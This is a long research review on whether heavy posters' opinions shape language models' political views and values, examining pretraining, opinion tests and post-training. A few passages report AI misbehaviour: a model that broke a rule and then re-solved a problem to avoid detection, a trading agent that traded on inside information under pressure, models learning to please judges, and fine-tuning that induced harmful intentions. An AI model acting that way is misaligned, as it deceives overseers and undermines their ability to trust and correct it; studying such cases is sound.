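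The match already existed in most of the base models, which fits the idea that pretraining shapes political views. But the match is weaker evidence than the experiments. Each correlation uses only eight points, and Ceron and colleagues say the correlations don't establish a cause. The political positions in the corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own.

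None of these studies varied the authors while keeping the subject and amount of text the same. Researchers could do this using Reddit's usernames, by training one model on all the comments in a set of communities and another on the same number of tokens with a cap on each user's contribution. If the models answered neutral questions differently but answered prompts in a distinctive style similarly, that would support the mixture account and directly measure the effect of prolific posters.

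### When repetition adds little

Much of the evidence on repetition concerns facts, which are easier to count than opinions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) shows that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. On this scale, going from 10 to 100 mentions helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, which takes ten times as many additional mentions.

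Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as the products of imaginary companies, and inserted them into corpora in varied wording to control how often each one was mentioned. Models' accuracy on these facts rose steeply over the first few hundred mentions and hardly at all near 1,000. Once a factual claim has appeared about 1,000 times, a prolific writer who repeats it adds almost nothing to a model's knowledge of it.

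Their main result is that repeating a fact in one language does little to help a model answer questions about it in another. In a small model trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in one language helped about 1% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it helped about 6% as much. If opinions transferred at similar rates, Naver's commenters would mainly affect answers in Korean. Opinions may transfer more easily, though, since Ceron and colleagues cite work in which changing a model's political leaning in one language also affected its leaning in others.

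Repetition may not teach a model about a subject that makes up too little of the corpus. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but learned about 80% of the facts in them when they made up 40%. A smaller model recalled almost nothing when they made up 20%, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

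Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its average error most by storing the information that improves its predictions most for the space it uses, and below a certain share of the training text, the biographies improve them too little to be stored. This threshold falls as models grow, so the percentages don't apply to today's largest models. Views also differ from birth dates because one general attitude can help predict thousands of different posts. But the result shows that the influence of rare text can be smaller than its share of the corpus, and even close to zero.

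How much a model learns from a text also depends on the rest of the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models stored about twice as much information per parameter when they trained on each fact 1,000 times instead of 100. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, the amount stored from facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two, even without any explanation of what the token meant. A web address at the top of a page could work similarly, so a model may learn more from a small, informative site than the site's volume of text suggests.

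A source's apparent credibility seems to matter much less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) taught models false facts and found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the training documents had little effect. Consistency and direct statements of the claim mattered more. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favour credible sources when two texts in the prompt disagree, but the researchers needed additional training to stop repetition from affecting the outcome.

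### Consistent and scattered claims

After a model has learned two rival claims, repeating one of them more can still change their relative probability. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the two were equally common and the errors all followed one false rule, the models gave them almost equal probability. This held in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

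When the false rule made up 60% of the solutions, a model gave it the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The model usually favored whichever rule was more common, even when that rule was false. This doesn't mean that it exaggerated the majority, because a model that perfectly imitated a corpus split 60 to 40 would rank the more common solution higher in every pair.

A model can favor correct solutions beyond their share of the data when each incorrect solution contains a different random mistake. When half of the solutions were correct, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. With four incorrect solutions for every correct one, it gave the correct solution 36%, rather than the 20% that counting alone would give. The smallest models showed no such preference, and larger models showed only a modest one.

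The comparison suggests that consistency matters as well as volume, though opinions differ from mathematics problems. A group that repeats one claim should have influence roughly in proportion to its share of the text. A group that writes as much but whose members disagree may have less, because their posts are harder to predict from one another.

### When a model exaggerates the majority

A model that has learned the proportions in its corpus exactly may still give the most common answer too often, because of how software chooses tokens from its predictions. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the proportions unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

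Suppose 80% of prolific users hold an opinion, compared with 30% of everyone else, and the prolific 10% again write 80% of the posts. Then 35% of people hold the opinion, but it appears in 70% of posts. If a single token decides which side an answer takes, the opinion appears in 70% of answers at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5, and all of them at 0, where the view of the other 65% of people never appears.

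In the first worked example, a low temperature has the opposite effect. The strong view appears in 35% of the posts, but at a temperature of 0.5 it would appear in only 22% of the answers. So prolific posters gain from low temperatures only if their view is the most common one in the text that fits the prompt.

Consistent wording also matters. Suppose the 35% always use the same phrase, while the other 65% express their view in ten equally common ways. Each of those ways accounts for only 6.5%, so at a temperature of 0 the model would produce the phrase used by the 35%. Krestnikov describes a similar effect with scattered errors, where the correct solution can be the most probable output because the different errors divide the remaining probability. A repeated slogan can therefore become the model's answer even when most posts disagree with it.

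*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on several experts can outperform all of them at a low temperature, which makes it favor its most likely answers. This works like a majority vote that cancels the experts' individual mistakes. The vote helps when a question has a right answer, but on a moral or political question it removes minority positions and gives more weight to people who write more.

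*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that the training objective itself favours common patterns over rare ones. This is only partly right, because a model that minimizes the penalty perfectly assigns a 2% probability to a continuation that occurs in 2% of cases. A model can still lose rare patterns if it has too little capacity to learn them, as with the invented biographies.

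Sourati and colleagues also review post-training, where the evidence for a loss of variety is more direct. Training on people's preferences tends to make models more coherent and better at following instructions, but it reduces the range of styles they produce. The review cites work suggesting that raising the temperature is not enough to restore the lost variety. Post-training can also change which answer a model gives most often, so the answer that a finished assistant overrepresents may no longer be the most common one in the posts it learned from.

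## Whose opinions language models express when tested

The influence of prolific posters should be easiest to see in a base model, before post-training has changed its answers. People who post a lot about politics are more polarized than the public. If their posts set a base model's values, the model should pick the most extreme answers on a survey scale more often than human respondents do, or write about political opponents with more hostility than most people would.

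This prediction is about how extreme a model's answers are, not which side they favour. Political posting on Twitter favoured Democrats in 2020 and slightly favoured Republicans in 2024, so a model could absorb the posters' polarization and lean either way. Most tests of language models measure only an average lean to the left or right, which can hide polarization, so they are a poor way to check the prediction.

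### How an opinion test works

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that many later tests follow. The researchers gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, with the answers labelled A, B, C and so on. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each letter as the next token. If A got 40%, they treated the model like a population in which 40% of people chose A.

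The researchers then compared these percentages with the survey answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their score is

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, and the distance is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that would turn one set of percentages into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose the public and three imaginary models answer a question about how much they trust scientists:

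| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Polarized model | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Model that always gives the public's top answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Model that guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.90 |

The model that guesses scores best of the three, although it has no opinion. This is a serious problem for interpreting the results.

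### The 2023 results and a rival reading

Four of the nine models were base models. Among ideological groups, all four matched moderates best and people who call themselves very liberal worst. The scores below are for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
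| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base models were also closest to people with low incomes, while OpenAI's two newest tuned models were closest to liberals and to people earning over $100,000. A tuned model from AI21 Labs still resembled the base models, so tuning on human feedback does not always have this effect.

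Text-davinci-003 matched every ideological group, including liberals, less well than davinci did. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on one answer, as in the third row of the example, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within each group.

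The base models' scores seem to contradict the prediction, since a model shaped by polarized posters shouldn't resemble moderates most. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a simpler explanation. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, about matters such as sex, income and health insurance, and found that the models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over every order of the answers, the base models' percentages were split almost evenly among the answers to every question.

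A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used, the groups with the most even answers are moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups the base models seemed to represent. People over 65 and widowed people have the least even answers in their categories, and they were among the groups that all the models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the order of the answers, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a model without opinions resembles moderates in any order.

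The 2023 scores for base models are therefore weak evidence about prolific posters. Scores on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, have the same problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger tuned models mostly land in its left-libertarian quarter. Models that respond to the format rather than the statements end up near the centre when the answer order varies. A score near the centre can thus come from a moderate model, a polarized one or one whose answers don't depend on the statements.

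Small models are especially sensitive to format. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the answer choices moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports that a small Llama 2 model's answers also changed a lot when a question asked whether to "forbid" something instead of whether to "allow" it.

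### Letting base models answer in their own words

Base models learn to continue text, so a fairer test lets them write an answer instead of choosing a letter. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of three base models and their post-trained versions. The researchers presented 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey as an interview, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's four answers. In some interviews, they described the person answering as a Democrat, a Republican, very liberal, very conservative, Protestant or well off. In others, they gave no description.

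| Model | Base: distance from survey | Post-trained: distance from survey | Base: differences between groups | Post-trained: differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 69% | 224% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 66% | 201% |
| Olmo 3 32B (3.1 after post-training) | 0.44 | 0.64 | 70% | 206% |

Answers spread evenly across the options would have a distance of 0.58, so the base models did better than guessing and two of the post-trained models did worse. The last two columns give the differences between groups in the models' answers as a percentage of the real differences. If two groups of Americans are 20 points apart, the base models would put them about 14 points apart and the post-trained models about 40.

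This is the most direct evidence on the prediction, and the results go against it. Base models made political groups look more alike than they are, and only the post-trained versions exaggerated the differences between them. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models' answers for a given group also vary much less than real people's, often so much less that minority views disappear.

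The result is still not decisive. If a base model sometimes stopped answering as the person it was assigned, the groups' answers would look more alike even if the model had learned polarized views. Mistakes in sorting the replies would have the same effect. The distances also don't show whether the base models' errors were towards the ends of the scale or towards the middle.

The interview format may matter even more. If a model weights authors by how well the prompt fits their writing, a polite interview about economics will draw on journalists and survey reports more than on people who argue on forums. Two of the three base models also come from the Olmo 3 family, whose main corpus has no separate Reddit portion. The opinions of prolific posters would be most likely to show up in a test that used a model trained on plenty of forum text and a prompt that anyone could have written.

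Unfinished sentences produce much more partisan text. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 of them to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". When a sentence began with the name of a conservative think tank or a civil liberties group, the base model continued in that organization's voice. The post-trained model gave a balanced summary each time.

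The base model's completions fit the prediction better than the interview answers do, because each takes a side and the sides vary. But few people with mild opinions write a sentence that begins "Medicare for All would", and many of the people who write one are paid to, so the completions may reflect campaign groups and columnists as much as prolific forum users. Tam didn't ask members of the public to finish the same sentences, so there is no baseline for judging how partisan the model's completions are.

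There is even less evidence about hostility, because none of these opinion tests measures it. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) instead searched for extremist writing in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a training dataset. For each of three definitions of extremism, one language model flagged documents and a second confirmed 150 to 176 of them. Mattheis, who studies extremism, read 30 of the confirmed documents and judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech without an extremist narrative. If those 30 are typical, at least one in about 2,000 to 2,500 Dolma documents is extremist or hateful.

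That is a lower limit, since the researchers could not check for documents the models had missed. It also excludes ordinary insults, which made up most of the hostility in the Naver comments. A proper test would have both base models and people continue neutral openings to comments, then score both sets of text for hostility.

### What current assistants answer

Finished assistants lean left on most questionnaires, but the lean can disappear when the questions are concrete. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates. All 66 landed in a narrow region left of the centre of the Swiss parliament, whether they came from American, Chinese or European companies. Their answers were more alike than those of politicians from the same party.

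Barmettler then gave nine leading models summaries of 48 Swiss referendums. One model refused to answer almost every time. On the questionnaire, the other eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party. On the referendums, they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

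Part of the change comes from the format, because the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only yes or no. Some models may also have known the results, since the votes date back to 2021. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 98% of the referendums. Grok and Mistral voted no on most proposals from either side. Asking about concrete decisions doesn't always remove the lean, however. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) found that leading models were left-leaning or centrist when predicting votes on real motions, with a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

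Assistants differ more when they are free not to answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which the imaginary user mentioned political views before asking a question. On abortion, GPT agreed with whichever side the user was on, and Google's Gemma refused to take a side with anyone. Claude gave its position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas an earlier version had agreed with both.

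A questionnaire that permits only "agree" or "disagree" would hide these differences. Tam argues that it can also make a model appear to lean left, because a model that would normally present both sides has to pick one, and its default choices may happen to be the ones scored as left-wing. Timoneda's conversations and the forced answers both come from finished products, so neither can show what the models learned from prolific posters before post-training.

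### Following opinions through training

With open models, researchers can compare the opinions in the training data with those the model expresses at each stage of training. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in pretraining corpora, and that the imbalance was larger in the post-training data for Olmo 3. The example conversations used in the first stage of post-training contained 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the main pretraining corpus. Political documents made up 2.6% of the examples, compared with 6% of the corpus.

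The researchers measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting guides. They worded each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, which greatly reduces the effect of wording. Across eight policy issues, the positions of the Olmo 3 base model correlated at 0.92 with those in its main corpus. After the model was trained on the example conversations, its positions correlated at 0.96 with those in that new data. The weakest correlation, 0.66 for an older model, Pythia, was not statistically significant.

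Olmo 3 favoured the same side of each issue before and after post-training, but often more strongly afterwards. This suggests that the model got its leanings from pretraining and that post-training reinforced them. But the post-training data also favoured that side on every issue, so the comparison can't show what would happen if pretraining and post-training favoured different sides.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) changed the post-training data directly. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two public sets of example conversations. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

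The two datasets produced different opinions from the same base model. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. Training on it raised the probability of a supportive reply about immigration by 15 points and left the probability of a neutral one almost unchanged.

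The next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the model's opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The two answers in such pairs mostly differ in style rather than opinion. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, one common method raised support for immigration by 53 points, while another hardly changed it. The study did not examine pretraining, so it can't show how much of the original opinions came from prolific posters. It does show that a few thousand training steps can hide or replace those opinions.

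In a study of international disputes, post-training seemed to create the models' opinions entirely. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and their post-trained versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents. Six of the base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1 after post-training. In six of the seven pairs, the change favoured the developer's home country, though with so few pairs this could be chance.

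That conflicts with the finding that Olmo 3 already had clear opinions as a base model, but the difference may come from the method. Bladon and Bent read the probabilities of the letters A and B and averaged over both orders of the options, the same correction that made base models look neutral about everything in the census study. They acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that the test did not bring out. The test did work on the post-trained Qwen, but that model had learned to answer questions, and the test may not work on one that hasn't.

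### What else could explain a lean

An opinion test compares the end of a long process with the public, and prolific posters can affect only one step of it. Suppose researchers could measure support for some policy at every step:

| Whose support | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| The public | 30% |
| People who write on the sites in the corpus, each counted once | 40% |
| Posts on those sites | 50% |
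| Answers from the base model | 48% |
| Answers from the finished assistant | 60% |

The assistant is 30 points away from the public, but only the 10-point gap between writers and posts exists because some people write more than others.

The mix of sources in a training corpus determines whose writing a model learns from. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* describes Reddit's users as mostly male, younger than average and liberal-leaning. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so its corpus could have leaned left even if all Reddit users had posted equally often. On American Twitter in 2018, the Democratic share of tweets differed from the Democratic share of users by less than one percentage point. The choice of sites therefore probably affects party lean more than the concentration of posting within them does, though the reverse could be true for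 polarization.

Filtering seems to have little effect on which way a corpus leans overall. The corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared came from different developers with different filters, yet they leaned the same way on all eight issues. The strength of the lean varied for some positions, particularly on the economy and foreign policy. All the corpora were mostly English web text, so they share whatever bias comes from who writes on the English-speaking web.

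Comparing base models with finished ones shows the effect of post-training as a whole, and every such comparison here found one. It's harder to tell which part of post-training is responsible. People who rate answers bring their own opinions, which may be part of the cause. The raters for one early OpenAI model were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65, much like the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this similarity doesn't prove a connection, because the commercial models may have had different raters.

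Written rules are another possible cause. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and Timoneda notes that raters apply such rules along with their own judgment. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3% to 22% in Google's Gemma 3 and from 5% to 16% in Qwen 2.5, which may reflect developers' efforts to keep models out of politics. Rules with no political purpose can also matter. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues in which training larger models to be truthful made them more left-leaning.

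Finally, some of the lean may come from the test. Barmettler's comparison is good evidence for this, because the same models scored left of centre on one test and near the centre on the other.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of prolific authors. The studies that link training data to models count documents, so they treat a thousand posts by one person the same as one post each by a thousand people. If Ceron and colleagues are right that models follow the political balance of their corpus, models would do so however many people wrote it. The study's data can't show whether that balance would change if each author counted once.

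### An experiment that would isolate prolific authors

The simplest test would be to cap each Reddit user's contribution, as suggested earlier. A better one would be to train two models on the same posts and change only how much each author counts. One model would train in the ordinary way, with every post counting equally. The other would train with each post's weight divided by the number of posts its author wrote, so that every author counts equally.

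Training models with intermediate weightings would show whether the effect grows steadily. If an author has n posts, their total weight could be proportional to n^b, where b is 1 for ordinary training and 0 for equal weight per author. In the ten-person forum, the most prolific member has 60% of the weight when b is 1, 37% when it is 0.5 and 17% when it is 0. If prolific posters influence the model's opinions, its answers should move closer to theirs as b increases.

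Giving each author equal weight would make the model depend heavily on a few posts by people who rarely write. If we apply the formula for the effective number of voices to posts, the forum's 100 posts would carry only as much information as 30 equally weighted ones. The model might then answer differently just because it had learned less. To control for this, the experiment could include a third model trained with the same set of weights assigned to posts at random. It would lose as much information as the author-weighted model without favouring occasional posters.

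The weights should also leave each community's share of the text unchanged. Otherwise, if prolific users write more about politics, counting authors equally would reduce the amount of political text, and the experiment would partly measure the effect of that reduction. Researchers could avoid this by adjusting the weights separately within each community and month.

The next step would be to survey the writers. Researchers could recruit Reddit users who agree to share their account names, as Pew did on Twitter, and make an extra effort to recruit the heaviest posters because there are so few of them. These users and a sample of the general public would answer the same questions as the models, in their own words. The questions should cover positions, strength of opinion and feelings toward each party. Everyone should also write a few comments that researchers can score for hostility.

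If volume weighting works as the theory says, the ordinary model's opinions should resemble the writers' opinions weighted by how much each person wrote, and the author-weighted model's should resemble those opinions weighted equally. Both models might still differ from the public, because Reddit users do, so only the difference between the two models would measure the influence of prolific posting.

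The prompts should include both neutral questions and questions in a distinctive style, since the mixture account predicts a bigger gap on the neutral ones. About 1,200 independent answers from each model would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one estimated for hateful comments on Naver (9.7% versus 6.4%). Training would be the expensive part, because each version would need several runs to show how much models differ by chance. Giving all the models the same post-training would then show whether any difference remains in a finished assistant.

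The survey would also help explain a negative result, in which the models all gave the same answers. If prolific and occasional writers held the same views, the models would have had no difference to learn. If the writers' views clearly differed, the failure would be in the fourth step of the argument, from the volume of text to a model's values.

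## Whether uneven authorship undermines the claim that models learn human values

Nobody has directly tested whether models learn human values or only the values of the people who write most, so for now the dispute depends on arguments and indirect evidence. "Learning human values" can mean either learning to describe what people value or acting on those values.

### The claim and the objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set out the claim in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where in the simulation to find them. Neural networks seem to avoid this problem with other complicated things. A network trained only to predict often represents "tree" very simply, for example as the activity of one neuron. Wentworth thinks this happens because the concept keeps the information about a tree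 that matters from a distance and drops details such as the position of each molecule. He gave a 70% chance that such networks would represent human values simply too. If they did, he gave further training only a 10% to 20% chance of producing an AI that acts on those values.

Advocates writing after chatbots became common are more confident. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their preferences to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that models learn good and bad from pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good.

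Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, from April 2026, develops the idea furthest. It argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas such as help and harm relate. A Reddit post calling taxes dumb contains no moral philosophy, but millions of such judgments teach a model that people often speak of taxes negatively. The example also shows a weakness in the argument. A fifth of Reddit's commenters write most of its comments, so how negative a picture of taxes the model learns depends on who complains about them. Cosmos Institute concedes that the prior depends on the makeup of the corpus, yet it also says that models "inherit all of us".

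Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had already disputed that in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that each step from going online to filtering a corpus favours people with dominant views. In the surveys the paper cites, women and girls were at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors. On Twitter, some people who received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs. Crawlers are less likely to find blogs with few links, such as those where some older people write about ageism. A list of banned words used to clean C4 also removed pages by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the population.

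Their evidence concerns who takes part, and they infer from it what views the text contains. The finding that pretraining corpora lean left doesn't refute their argument, since a corpus can lean left overall and still contain more misogyny than a survey would find. But their objection is mainly about which groups write and stay, rather than how much each person writes, so most of it would still apply if every author were counted once.

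Later critics question the goal as well as the data. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that tests should show whose values a model's outputs reflect and report a range of answers instead of a single score. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt that developers can ever finish aligning a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its possible uses and outputs.

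### Knowing a value and acting on it

One reply to Bender and colleagues is that a model can learn what prolific posters think without adopting their views. Someone who has seen photographs only of city parks may understand well what a tree is but have a poor idea of which species are common. Similarly, a model could learn what fairness means to people from a lopsided corpus, even if the corpus gave it a wrong estimate of how many people consider a particular tax unfair.

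A corpus also contains evidence about people who rarely post, such as opinion polls, election results, interviews and studies of who writes on Twitter. A model that has learned from these could estimate how many Americans support a policy and correct for the overrepresentation of frequent posters on forums. But a user would have to ask for the estimate rather than just give the model an unfinished sentence about the policy.

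The usual objection is that understanding human values is not enough. A contributor to *alignment is not that hard*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that the issue is whether an AI cares about human morality, not whether it understands it. An essay from Cosmos Institute considers a similar objection, that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not therefore a saint. As an example, it cites rare cases in which Anthropic's Mythos model reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The model needed some representation of the rule to hide that it had broken it.

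Instructions partly determine which values a model acts on. Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment by the safety organization Apollo Research in which a ChatGPT-based trading agent, under pressure from its managers, traded on inside information. The rate of such behaviour fell to almost 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso takes this as a sign that the model was trying to do what people wanted. It also means that the same knowledge of right and wrong supported opposite conduct, depending on who wrote the instructions.

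Training on people's judgments is meant to make the model act on its representation of human values, but Wentworth explains why this might fail. Judgments only roughly reflect what people value, so a model can score well either by using that representation or by learning what the judges reward, including answers that merely look good. Wentworth hoped for data accurate enough to lead the model to use its representation of human values but too noisy for it to learn the judges' quirks, and warned that such data may not exist.

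A model can know the views of prolific posters without acting on them, so it need not share those views. But when neither the instructions nor the judges settle a question, the model relies on the mixture of views it learned in pretraining, in which each writer's weight depends on how much they wrote.

### Choosing among the voices

A second reply is that post-training settles most questions by choosing among the many voices a model has learned. Andreas (2022) gives the simplest demonstration in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He invented an encyclopedia written in equal parts by three kinds of author. The first believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. He then trained a small model on 10,000 articles without labeling them by author.

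Of the articles the model generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second and 36% fitted only the third. The model had no beliefs of its own, but each article was usually consistent with one author's beliefs. After five statements, the kind of author could be identified from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first kind, 89% of its output matched that kind.

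Without a prompt, the model wrote in each kind of author's voice in proportion to that kind's share of the text. If the first kind had written 80% of the encyclopedia, a well-trained model would have written about 80% of its unprompted articles in that voice, whether the voice belonged to one author or a thousand. But Andreas should still have been able to produce the rarer voices by setting the model's internal state. Post-training might similarly bring out rarer voices in an assistant.

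*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) describes post-training roughly as follows. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, the real and fictional characters it can simulate. In the formal version, each post-training example is then evidence about one character, the Assistant. Personas that would have given the example's response gain probability, and the others lose it.

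This explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that nobody had asked for, it began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the prompts asked for insecure code, because writing it was no longer a sign of malice. Other researchers found that base models already contain a direction in their internal activity that, in finished assistants, separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant sits near helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may detect representations from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is. Anthropic adds that longer post-training may make future models less like personas.

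Developers can also influence the values a model learns. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that explains how they should behave and why. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, since traits such as comfort with being switched off are rare in fiction. Prolific posters have less influence on such a character, and the company's employees, a much smaller group, have more.

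How much post-training changes the starting odds depends on what its examples are about. In the first worked example, counting by volume instead of by person multiplied the odds of a strong view by about 2.5. If each relevant post-training example is 1.5 times as likely to come from a persona without that view, three examples more than offset this increase, and after ten the probability of the view is below 1% with either way of counting. But even thousands of examples that both personas would answer in the same way, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet, would leave the odds unchanged.

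Selecting examples can also give a model views that nobody chose. If the examples favour personas that sound like helpful professionals, the model may pick up political opinions common among professionals, even if no example mentions politics. This could help explain why the opinions of OpenAI's early tuned models best matched those of liberals and people with high incomes, though nobody has tested this explanation.

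The experiment with stories about AI systems partly fits this account, in that the benefit of the good examples outlasted post-training. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. The starting odds persisted on a subject that post-training had largely not addressed. However, the model pretrained on bad examples also ended up better than the one pretrained without them, which we would not expect if training simply updated the odds.

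Other research holds that pretraining has a lasting influence on models. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that training a model back towards an earlier stage is easier than training it forward. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this influence to pretraining corpora being vastly larger than the data used to align models. Neither paper establishes whether the influence moves models towards prolific posters' opinions in particular.

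Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well later training removes an existing preference. They first trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers, so that some copies always sided with one party. Further training on example answers removed the preference if the new examples were roughly balanced, but training on pairs of better and worse answers left the models close to where they began, even with balanced data. Some training sequences that rewarded the model's own sampled answers never restored balance with any mixture.

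The experiment shows that a balanced final stage of training doesn't guarantee a balanced model. But these preferences came from an earlier round of post-training, so opinions from pretraining may not be as hard to change. Liu and colleagues also found that models exaggerated whichever side was more common in their post-training data, though less so when they reasoned before answering. Smaller models trained on a partisan model's answers took on its preferences even when that data included no explicit opinion questions, so a model could pick up a lean that came from text it never trained on.

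### Whether prolific writers know more

Perhaps people who write a lot deserve extra weight because they are better informed. On Stack Overflow, 1% of users wrote about half of the answers, and many of them presumably know more about programming than the people they help. The accounts that posted the most news links on Twitter belonged mainly to institutions and professional journalists.

Readers of Amazon's film reviews could mark a review as helpful, which gives a rough measure of its quality. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that quality was not strongly related to how much a person wrote and was spread almost equally among reviewers. Two thirds of reviewers had written something that at least one reader marked as helpful. The most active reviewers still wrote most of the helpful reviews, because they wrote most of the reviews.

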